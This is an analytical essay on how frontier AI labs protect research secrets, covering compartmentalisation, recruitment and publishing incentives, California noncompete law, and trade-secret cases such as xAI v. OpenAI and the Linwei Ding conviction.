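Under a system OpenAI calls "information tenting", only people formally "read in" to a project may see or discuss the work. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*, gives the example of the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI restricted to designated team members during development. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says even senior staff are walled off from one another, depending on the project. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions closer vetting of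 staff, and McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, describes fingerprint scanners and computers that are never connected to the internet. Some of these measures belong to RAND's fourth level, but having a few of them doesn't put OpenAI at that level.

The tents also slowed collaboration and frustrated some teams, according to City AM. No figure for the slowdown is public, so it could be anywhere from minor to the 30% that would cancel out most leads.

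OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained that model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. Tenting can't prevent this, because anyone can collect the outputs by using the product.

The history of o1 is the nearest thing to a test of tenting. The secret seems to have held for ten months, until the release revealed part of it, and that is a long time when leads last only a few months. It is less clear whether tenting was the reason, since rivals may have been working on other things.

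Anthropic protects even information about how fast its research is going. In 2026 it let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

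Outside scrutiny of this kind also increases the number of people who know a lab's secrets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. Redaction keeps the public from seeing what they learn, but the evaluators will still know it, and some may later work for other labs.

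### When AI does more of the research

Automation might reduce the number of people who need to know each idea. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with humans on more than 90% of the research, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

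Rivals can't recruit those agents. If five people direct agents that do what fifty researchers used to do, the lab has to explain the method to only five people, and it can pay and monitor them far more easily than fifty. But Anthropic's figures measure who led the work, not who knew about it. The researchers whom Claude replaced on one task may have moved to a related one and may still hear about every result.

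The people who remain may also know more. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers and 40 important ideas, and 20 people know each idea. The average researcher knows four. Then agents take over most of the work, and the lab keeps ten researchers to direct them, five of whom know each idea. The average researcher now knows 20. Fewer people could leak any particular idea, but a single researcher who joined a rival could take half of the lab's important ideas along.

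In the earlier example, the lab loses 7 and a rival gains 3 for each leaked idea, so the lab would lose 280 if all 40 ideas leaked. Before automation, matching rivals' offers would have cost the lab 2,400, because each of 200 people could get an offer of up to 12. After automation, it would cost 600, because ten people could each get an offer of up to 60. That is much closer to affordable, but still more than twice what the lab would lose from the leaks. The offers may also be higher than this, since someone who understands how 20 ideas fit together is probably worth more to a rival than 20 separate hints.

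AI agents can also undo compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a large part of a lab's code might reveal one team's secrets to a member of another. At a lab where AI helps with nearly all the research, everyone who can question an assistant might then be able to learn a secret. The lab can restrict what each agent can access, but then the agents can't combine results from different teams, which is one of the main reasons to use them. KSL reports that Anthropic already screens every action its agents take and blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions in August. A similar screen could, in principle, stop agents from passing information between compartments.

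If a lab trains a model on its own research records, the model may learn the secrets in them. Someone who copied the weights might then get the methods as well as the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want labs to control the use of insights as training data from level two onwards. But a model that hasn't learned the lab's latest methods is likely to be a worse research assistant.

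Better AI would also help the rival that receives a leak. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. A departing researcher may not bring code, so the rival's agents would have a harder task than CORE-Bench. But a rival that heard one sentence about the second pass could ask its agents to try hundreds of versions, where it once might have needed to hire someone who had built it. It would still need enough compute to test them on large models, because the trick does nothing on small ones.

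The rival's agents might also find the idea without any leak. A lab could limit an idea to five people and find that the secrecy helped for only a few weeks. But if the lab's agents are better than its rivals', it may have moved on to the next idea by then.

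## Two views of what it takes to recruit researchers

A lab that keeps its ideas secret still has to recruit researchers to produce new ones. Some people think this forces a lab to publish, or at least to show outsiders how much progress it has made, because the best researchers won't join an employer that hides their work. Others think that money, shares, computing power, good colleagues and a mission are enough to attract them. If labs must publish to hire, each has to give away some knowledge deliberately, in addition to whatever departing employees take with them.

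### Publishing to attract staff

On 2 January 2016, when OpenAI was a few weeks old, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended openness as a way to hire. He was replying by email to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which AI very suddenly becomes far more capable. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building such a system. For the time being, he wrote in the text reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

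Elon Musk, an early funder, had received the email, and OpenAI (2024) released it in a post responding to his lawsuit. OpenAI used it to show Musk had accepted that the company need not share its science. The post's main text includes Musk's reply, "Yup", but cuts off Sutskever's sentence just before the part about recruitment.

The strategy of openness suited a new lab, which had few secrets to lose and nearly all its staff still to find. A lab with a lead has more to lose, and Sutskever expected the policy to end. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI therefore had to hire people whom Google also wanted. Musk forwarded Sutskever's email about the strategy the same day. The published thread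 contains a reply signed "Demis", apparently from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, so OpenAI's main competitor seems to have received its recruiting strategy almost immediately.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Researchers prefer employers that let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because this builds their reputation among peers and potential employers. Bostrom compared them to programmers who write free software partly to show how good they are. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who gain the most from it. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason not to keep trade secrets.

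Bostrom also gave reasons why a company might still profit from an idea it has published. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so the inventor is the only one using it for a while after publication. A company can also profit from owning something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Its competitors can copy the technique, but the company still earns money from its own deposits. A frontier lab's equivalent would be its chips. A lab with far more of them than anyone else could publish a better training method and still benefit from it the most.

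But the potential employers who notice a researcher's papers include the lab's rivals. A paper that makes a young researcher glad to have joined the lab also shows competitors whom to recruit, and the lab then has to match their offers. Publishing might therefore make it easier to hire researchers but raise the cost of keeping them.

Apple tried the opposite policy, long keeping its research findings secret, but gave it up. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, told a large AI conference in Barcelona that Apple would start publishing. The goal was to attract and retain top researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that the first paper came out later that month. Apple's researchers had submitted it on 15 November,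 three weeks before the announcement. It described how to train image-recognition software on computer-generated pictures, which is useful to other researchers but reveals little about any coming product.

A month before the announcement, Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said secrecy could stop Apple from hiring the best people. Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* repeats his explanation that he attracted talented people to Facebook by offering them open research. He thought an employer who forbids researchers to talk about their work ruins their careers.

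LeCun was competing with Apple for staff, so it was in his interest to say this. Apple's change of policy is better evidence, because the company gave up some secrecy it valued. But the change shows only that Apple's managers believed publishing would help them hire. Neither Apple nor Bostrom offered figures on how many researchers had turned down a secretive employer, or how many joined Apple afterwards because they could publish.

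Many of the people companies hired at the time came from universities, where careers depend on publishing papers. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that for about a decade, big technology companies drew academics away with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake, leading companies began asking staff to keep their achievements secret, and some told them to stop publishing. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy".

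Some labs now publish in only certain fields. In early 2024 Anthropic said it was committed to publishing all its safety research, but it held back findings about how to make models more capable. Its safety researchers can therefore build public reputations that are mostly unavailable to colleagues who improve pretraining.

### How a lab can prove that it is ahead

A candidate choosing between labs wants to know which is ahead, because this affects what the company's shares will be worth and how interesting the work will be. The candidate can't see inside the labs, and learns very little from recruiters, who will all claim that their lab is doing brilliantly. To be convincing, a lab has to send what economists call a signal, by doing something that a weaker lab couldn't do or would find too expensive.

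Suppose a lab offers a candidate shares that will be worth $40 million if it is ahead of its rivals and $4 million if it isn't. The candidate thinks there is a 25% chance that the lab is ahead, so the shares seem worth $13 million on average. The lab then announces a result. The candidate believes that 90% of labs in the lead could have produced it, but only 10% of other labs could have.

Out of 100 labs in this position, 25 would be ahead, and 22.5 of those would produce the result. So would 7.5 of the other 75. Since 22.5 of the 30 labs with the result would be ahead, the candidate should now think there is a 75% chance that this lab is ahead. The same shares now seem worth $31 million, so the lab has made its offer $18 million more attractive.

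If half the weaker labs could have produced the result, the candidate's estimate would rise only to 37.5%, and the shares would seem worth $17.5 million. An impressive announcement therefore helps little with hiring if a weaker lab could have made it too.

We can also use these invented figures to estimate when a lab would gain by giving away a secret. Convincing four candidates would be worth $72 million to the lab, slightly more than the $70 million that the leader in the earlier example lost when a rival learned its secret. A lab hiring a large team might rationally publish the secret, unless it could convince candidates more cheaply.

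There are usually cheaper ways, and they differ in how much they tell rivals.

| Signal | Why it is hard for a weaker lab to fake | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| A paper with the full method | Other researchers can repeat the work | The method, and who worked on it |
| A result without the method | Outsiders can check the answer, if the lab chooses a suitable problem | That the result is possible, and that this lab has reached it |
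| A public release | Anyone can try the model | How good it is, what it costs to use, and outputs they can try to train on |
| Named credit | Colleagues would know if it was false | Whom to recruit, and sometimes how the lab divides up the work |

Crediting researchers by name mainly shows candidates that they would get some recognition if they joined. It doesn't prove much about the lab, because a weak lab can do it too. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, withheld the model's size, training data and training method, but credited a long list of staff by name, grouped by what they had worked on. A researcher could point to that list in a job application, and a rival's recruiter could use it to find the people who had run pretraining.

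A lab can also delay publication, as Google DeepMind now does with some papers. The method is then less useful to rivals, but it is also weaker evidence of who is ahead today.

Finally, the lab could show its work privately to candidates who sign a nondisclosure agreement. This avoids telling the whole industry, but it brings back Arrow's problem with selling information. If the lab shows ten candidates how the "second pass" trick works and four accept the job, six leave knowing the trick, and some of them will probably join a rival. The lab would do better to show candidates only the results. They would still learn that a large saving is possible, but not how to get it.

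### The chatbot that Google did not release

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined, partly over safety concerns, to release a chatbot he had worked on with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas. The two founded Character.AI and opened their own chatbot to the public in 2022.

Google had published a paper on an early version of the chatbot, called Meena, in January 2020, and Shazeer already had public credit as a co-author of the transformer paper. But he and De Freitas couldn't get Google's permission to let the public use what they had built. Their departure supports the view that a lab has to let the public use its work to keep some people, but it is poor evidence that the lab has to publish its research.

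It is hard to be sure even about the effect of releases, because starting a company also gave the two founders ownership and control. They might have left Google even if it had released the chatbot.

Releasing the chatbot in 2021 would have shown rivals how well a large model could hold a conversation, more than a year before ChatGPT did. Google's refusal kept that from them for a while, but the two people who left knew far more about the system than a release would have revealed. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, according to Axios. When Shazeer left again for OpenAI in June 2026, Google had been offering chatbots to the public for three years, so he probably didn't leave over a refusal to release one.

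### A gold medal for an unreleased model

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The score was high enough for a gold medal. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

This was a well-chosen signal. The problems were only days old, so the model could not have memorised the solutions, and OpenAI posted its proofs for anyone to check. Three former medallists had graded them for the company. To fake the result, a weaker lab would have needed mathematicians to write the proofs and staff who kept quiet about it. The result showed candidates what OpenAI could do, but nobody outside the company could tell how much computing power the model had used.

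The announcement also showed candidates that OpenAI had something better in reserve than its released models, without giving customers or competitors access to it.

Rivals learned only a little about the method. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, attributed it to general advances in trial-and-error training and in letting a model compute for longer before it answers, rather than to a system built specially for mathematics. A lab working on specialised mathematics software might have changed its plans after reading this, but it would still have had to work out how to do the training.

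Google DeepMind almost certainly didn't need the hint from OpenAI. Two days later it announced the same score for its own general-purpose model, graded by the contest's official markers, and it couldn't have built that system in so little time. The matching score also made OpenAI's signal less useful for hiring, because it set both labs apart from the rest of the industry but didn't help a candidate choose between them.

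Wei made the announcement under his own name and credited colleagues, so the people responsible got worldwide attention without writing a paper. That might well appeal to potential recruits. But OpenAI did not present the announcement as an attempt to recruit, and it also had investors and customers to impress.

### Hiring without papers or products

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best example of a lab that has hired researchers while showing outsiders almost nothing. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, eight years after writing that OpenAI should share its work to attract staff. He said the company would build no products before it had a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as wanting to keep the company "fully insulated from the outside pressures" that other labs face.

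Three months later SSI had raised $1 billion with ten staff and no product (Peers, *What SSI's $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*). By July 2025 it had about 50 staff. Gross, then its chief executive, left that summer for Meta, which was making researchers very large offers, and there were rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI. Sutskever wrote to staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do" (SSI, 2025).

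A year later the company had still released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It had raised more than $7 billion and was worth $32 billion. It had just over 50 employees, so a researcher who joins SSI shares its chips with very few people. The company had raised about $140 million per employee, most of which presumably goes on computing power, not pay.

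A lab can recruit without publishing, at least if Sutskever runs it. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the modern boom in AI, and he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Candidates knew how good he was because he had spent years publishing and working on famous systems. SSI may be relying on the reputation he built through that open work. An unknown founder who was just as secretive would have much more trouble convincing researchers that the lab was worth joining.

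SSI also needs only a few dozen people who are happy to work out of public view, while the largest labs employ thousands. Its staff barely grew between July 2025 and August 2026, though this might be because Sutskever wants a small team. Nobody outside the company knows how many people it tried and failed to hire.

The secrecy may even attract some candidates. Sutskever argued in a 2016 email that publishing could help a reckless developer build unsafe AI. A researcher who agrees would rather not publish their best ideas. A lab that keeps dangerous knowledge to itself could also appeal to people who want its leaders to use their power responsibly.

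SSI did, however, give the chipmaker Nvidia a rare look at its secret research before Nvidia invested in the company in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) expects the partnership to increase SSI's computing power tenfold. The investment is a signal to recruits, because a technically expert company saw the research and then invested heavily. But Nvidia is not a neutral judge, because it sells the chips that SSI will use. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Nvidia invested about $5 billion and will probably recoup it through purchases of its processors.

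Investors may also end the secrecy. In August 2026, Globes reported that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI intended to launch its first language model within days. By early December, no launch had been reported. Meanwhile, outsiders were speculating that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after training, by updating its weights as it reads. If the rumour is accurate, rivals have learned which problem SSI thinks it can solve, even though the company has published nothing about it.

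The pressure came from the investors paying for the chips. This matters even if researchers don't care about papers, because computing power is supposed to be one of the things that attracts them instead. A lab that can't show investors progress will eventually run short of computing power unless it earns enough from customers, which requires a release.

The larger labs can offer things that SSI can't. In June 2026 Axios pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, which could make their shares more attractive than those of companies already on the stock market. Famous researchers also attract other researchers, so a lab that hires one may need less publicity to recruit more people, though it may lose several if that researcher leaves.

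By early 2024, OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced research, according to Albergotti, much as Sutskever had planned. It no longer needed papers to prove that it was a serious lab, because hundreds of millions of people could use ChatGPT. The product was far less useful than papers to anyone trying to copy OpenAI's methods.

### How many researchers insist on publishing

Suppose five labs each want to hire 20 of the world's 100 best researchers, and 30 of the 100 would take a pay cut for the freedom to publish. If all five labs forbid publishing, those 30 have to accept the ban or give up frontier research. A university would let them publish but could offer them far less computing power. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told Albergotti that its researchers often complain of having too little even for a doctoral thesis.

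Suppose one lab allows publishing. It can fill all 20 of its jobs from the 30 and pay them less. The other four labs still have 80 people for their 80 jobs, but they can no longer choose from the whole field. If the 20 who went elsewhere are about average for the group, this hardly matters. If they are the most inventive, the secretive labs could lose their lead. The second outcome is more likely if Bostrom's guess about the most able young researchers is right, though he was writing when more employers allowed publishing.

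Apple's secrecy stood out in 2016 because Google and Facebook let their researchers publish. By early 2024 most leading companies had become secretive, and Albergotti described Meta as the "lone outlier" for its openness. The older evidence shows that a company may have trouble hiring if it is much more secretive than its competitors, but it doesn't cover the case where they are all about equally secretive. A researcher who would have refused to join Apple in 2015 might accept similar rules at a frontier lab today, because the alternatives are no better.

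Wage studies can help measure how much salary researchers will give up for the freedom to publish. Here they would need to measure the preferences of a very small group, many of whom already have enough money that another large offer may not change their minds.

### Whether credit inside a lab can replace public credit

People who think labs can recruit without publishing expect promotions, interesting projects and the respect of colleagues to replace papers as rewards. This is probably true for some researchers. The people best able to judge a new pretraining method mostly work at frontier labs, and their praise may mean more than an anonymous conference reviewer's. Staff also move between labs often, so a researcher with no recent papers can get a job at a competitor because former colleagues there vouch for them.

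This works less well for a young researcher whom few people know. Shazeer could have published nothing after 2017 and still had labs trying to hire him. Someone who joined a lab straight from university and spent three years on secret work would have no papers from that time to list on their CV. They could describe their skills in an interview, but not in much detail without breaking a promise to their employer.

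That may suit the employer, since rivals are less likely to bid for somebody they have never heard of. Secrecy could therefore make staff easier to keep but harder to hire. A candidate who expects this will ask for higher starting pay to compensate for being less visible later. Pakes and Nitzan described the reverse contract, in which the scientist accepts lower pay early on because a raise will follow.

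Compartmentalisation makes internal credit harder to give. If only ten people may know about the second pass, everyone else at the lab sees a better model without knowing whom to thank. The lab could announce that the inventor had done something important without saying what, and attach a large bonus, but colleagues would have to take the managers' word for it. The researchers with the most valuable secrets would get the least recognition, inside the lab and outside, and they are the ones a rival would most like to hire.

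## What the law lets a departing researcher take along

A researcher who resigns from a lab in California can start work for its closest competitor the next day. They may use any skills they have learned, but not the old lab's trade secrets. In London, Google DeepMind can keep some departing employees from working for competitors for up to a year. A lab in California has to rely on trade-secret law, which so far has worked much better against researchers who copy files than against those who use what they remember.

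### California's ban on noncompetes

California has banned noncompete agreements since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson traced Silicon Valley's job-hopping to this rule.

Some federal courts used to make an exception to California's ban on noncompetes for narrow restrictions that left most of a market open to the person leaving. California's supreme court rejected that exception in 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*. Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm, and his contract barred him for 18 months from doing similar work for clients he had recently served. He could still have worked for anyone else, but the court held the restriction void. A frontier lab therefore can't make a noncompete enforceable in California by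 limiting it to, say, pretraining work at three named competitors for six months.

Two further laws took effect on 1 January 2024. Under one of them, Senate Bill 699, a noncompete that is void in California stays void wherever the employee signed it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Employees can sue a company that tries to enforce one, and recover their legal fees if they win. California law therefore protects a researcher who takes a job in San Francisco despite a noncompete that is valid in another state, though a court in that state may still enforce it.

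Assembly Bill 1076 wrote the *Edwards* decision into the statute. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to write individually to staff whose contracts contained a void noncompete, including anyone who had left since the start of 2022. Failing to do so counts as unfair competition, for which the state can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The letters were needed because, as the California Legislature found, employers in the state still had people sign clearly void clauses, which a researcher who doesn't know the law may obey.

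Since January 2026 California has also restricted contracts that make employees pay for leaving. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) suggests that trade-secret lawsuits may increase as a result, because employers have lost another way to keep employees. The law has exceptions and applies only to contracts signed since it took effect. Labs can still pay in shares that researchers forfeit if they leave early, because losing shares they haven't yet earned doesn't put them in debt.

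An employer can forbid its current employees to work for a competitor, which leaves some room for garden leave even in California. One engineer who left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI in 2025 spent time on garden leave first, according to xAI's complaint. But Californian employees can normally resign whenever they like. A clause that forced them to stay on the payroll for a year would look much like a noncompete, and a court might well refuse to enforce it.

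The main exception to section 16600 is for people who sell a business. An owner who sells their whole stake can promise the buyer not to compete in the area where the business operated, for as long as the buyer carries it on. Without this exception, a founder could sell a company and then open an identical one nearby. A lab that buys a start-up can therefore bind its founders to a non-compete agreement, which it could not do if it only hired them.

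The exception applies only to owners, so the start-up's other engineers remain free to leave unless they have a real stake to sell. In 1984, a California appeals court refused to let a medical practice get around the ban by requiring a doctor to buy a small shareholding. AI companies have also often hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company, as Google did with Character.AI in 2024. If nobody sells the business, the exception may not apply, and the lab may have paid billions for people who can leave again, as Shazeer did when he went to OpenAI less than two years after Google brought him back.

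### Skill, memory and secrets

Trade-secret law is the remaining restriction. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company must show that it had valuable information that was not generally known, that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that someone misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. California has a similar law.

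Neither law makes an exception for memory. A researcher who rebuilds the "second pass" training trick from memory is using the old lab's secret, as is one who brings the code. In practice, copying is far easier to prove than use from memory, because it leaves records.

| What the researcher brings | May they use it at a Californian rival? | Could the old lab prove that they did? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment about which alarming training curves to ignore | Yes, as ordinary skill | There is nothing to prove |
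| A method that another lab has since published | Yes | There is nothing to prove |
| The exact schedule for the second pass, from memory | No, if the lab kept it secret | Seldom |
| The knowledge that two obvious variants fail | Probably not | Almost never |
| Code or documents | No | Often, because computers record copying |

Knowing what doesn't work, such as which experiments failed, can be a trade secret, since it saves a competitor money. But a researcher can't forget that a variant failed, and can't reasonably be expected to recommend it to a new employer. If a colleague proposes it, the researcher may keep quiet or look doubtful, and a court could not easily tell whether that reaction came from the former employer's secret or from good judgment.

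Some American courts have accepted that certain jobs can't be done without using a former employer's secrets. Under this doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a court can bar someone from a job without evidence that they have disclosed anything, even if they never signed a noncompete. In the best-known case, from 1995, a federal appeals court kept a PepsiCo manager from starting at a rival drinks company for several months because he knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year. A researcher who moves from one lab's pretraining team to another's would be an obvious candidate for such an order.

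California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a noncompete after the fact. Another California decision, *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), held that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, judges may restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

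The state's rejection of inevitable disclosure suits researchers, and it is hard to see how the state could keep its ban on noncompetes otherwise. Nearly everyone worth recruiting from a frontier lab knows something secret, so courts that accepted the doctrine could keep almost all of them from moving.

### The engineers who left xAI for OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. That September, xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had organised the departures to obtain the secrets of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The case is the most direct test so far of whether a frontier lab can use trade-secret law against another lab that hires its staff.

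xAI had some striking allegations. It said one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Another, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to his own device. Both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), two other leavers admitted keeping work chats on their personal devices. Someone else tried, after starting at OpenAI, to open an xAI document about running data centres more efficiently, but couldn't get in.

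OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) answered that other people had done all of these things. Li never worked for OpenAI, which withdrew its job offer. By xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the files before he started. The recruiter had sent Li a link to online storage the day before he allegedly uploaded the code, but OpenAI said the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits.

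On 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI and gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would make a plausible case. Lin thought they did not. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. xAI had not alleged that anyone used its secrets at OpenAI, or given facts to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to take them. Lin reasoned that if an employee's taking files were enough to make the next employer liable, companies would be at risk whenever they hired someone who had secretly copied something before leaving.

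xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her view that it should have done the investigating before it sued.

The new complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI had just released Grok 4, and it alleged that OpenAI knew its own next update "could not compete" on complex reasoning. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI also said OpenAI was behind in the reinforcement learning and post-training methods that Li understood. This time the court had to consider an alleged leak through an interview. In its original complaint, xAI dated the presentation to 13 July, nearly two weeks before it says Li copied its files, so anything he disclosed that day need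 not have come from those files.

Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend it. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as calling questions about a candidate's previous work "a routine part of the hiring process". She found that such questions alone did not suggest that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that Lin saw nothing sinister in OpenAI trying to work out where Li would fit best.

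A lab in California can now be fairly confident that the law lets it ask candidates what they worked on. Asking someone from the second-pass team to describe a hard problem they solved is a standard interview question. If the candidate reveals a secret in answering, they may have broken the law, but the lab probably hasn't unless it knew or should have known that it was hearing one.

But Lin did not rule that no secrets leaked. OpenAI told the court in October 2025 that the presentation never took place, but the case ended before the two sides had to exchange evidence, so the public still doesn't know whether that is true. Her ruling also doesn't protect a recruiter who asks for the training schedule itself or makes a job depend on handing it over. Other judges can decline to follow the ruling because it is a single trial judge's decision.

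### The separate case against Li

xAI had sued Li a month before it sued OpenAI. In its account, Li sold millions of dollars' worth of company shares in two batches, on 23 and 25 July 2025, and copied its secrets on the second of those days. He resigned three days later with a job at OpenAI due to start on 19 August. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports that the company discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine check of its security logs. xAI also alleges that Li admitted it. He has denied wrongdoing, and the case was still active when Lin dismissed the one against OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

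Lin, who presided over both cases, was much quicker to act against Li. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over devices and passwords for inspection. It also barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone, and from discussing the subject with competitors' staff.

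While it lasted, the order did much of what a noncompete would have done. xAI could get the order because it had evidence of copied files. If Li had left with only what he remembered, the company would have had far less to show a judge. Anyone who copies files when leaving a California lab therefore risks losing the freedom to change employers that state law would otherwise give them.

The order also hurt xAI's other case. OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer, so he never had the chance to use anything there, and xAI could not argue that he did. Beck Reed Riden points out that a company may have to choose between stopping a leak early and later winning damages from the competitor.

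Li also faces a criminal investigation. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room and took phones and computers. Li has refused to answer many of xAI's questions, relying on his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison for each count.

### Proving that a model contains a secret

If Lin had let the case against OpenAI continue, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used xAI's secrets. Beck Reed Riden doubts that an outsider could show this, since even the people who build large models don't fully understand how they work.

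This explanation is only partly convincing. Nobody could find the second pass by inspecting a model's weights, but it would be easy to spot in the training code, where a few lines would repeat the hard documents near the end. The rival's records would also include the experiments that led to it. But a company can see an opponent's internal records only after persuading a judge that its case is plausible, and the best evidence for that is in those records.

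Courts sometimes accept indirect evidence of copying. In a 2019 case the self-driving car company WeRide accused a former chief executive and a hardware manager of taking its code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after the manager left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, where WeRide's code would have needed it. The judge granted an injunction while the case continued. In an earlier case, two design programs shared the same odd bugs, which strongly suggested copied code.

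Such clear signs are rare at frontier labs. Fast progress by itself proves little, as the quick imitations of o1 showed. A researcher who rewrites the second pass from memory won't reproduce the old lab's bugs. The rival's customers will see only that its next model is somewhat better, which they would expect anyway.

How quickly a competitor adopts a stolen idea could be better evidence if the idea were unusual enough. Suppose a lab kept a method secret for a year while everyone else worked on something different, and one competitor adopted it ten weeks after hiring the method's inventor. A judge might be persuaded that the method was stolen. The lab would still need to find out that the competitor had adopted it, which is harder now that labs publish less.

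### Copied files and requests for parts

The clearest conviction so far involved copied files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, pasted confidential material into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Over about a year from May 2022, he took thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. During that time he was also discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

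Prosecutors could show the jury what Ding took and when, because every upload left a record. They did not have to prove that a working supercomputer in China contained Google's designs. His case offers little guidance on researchers who change labs without taking files, which is how most knowledge probably moves between American companies.

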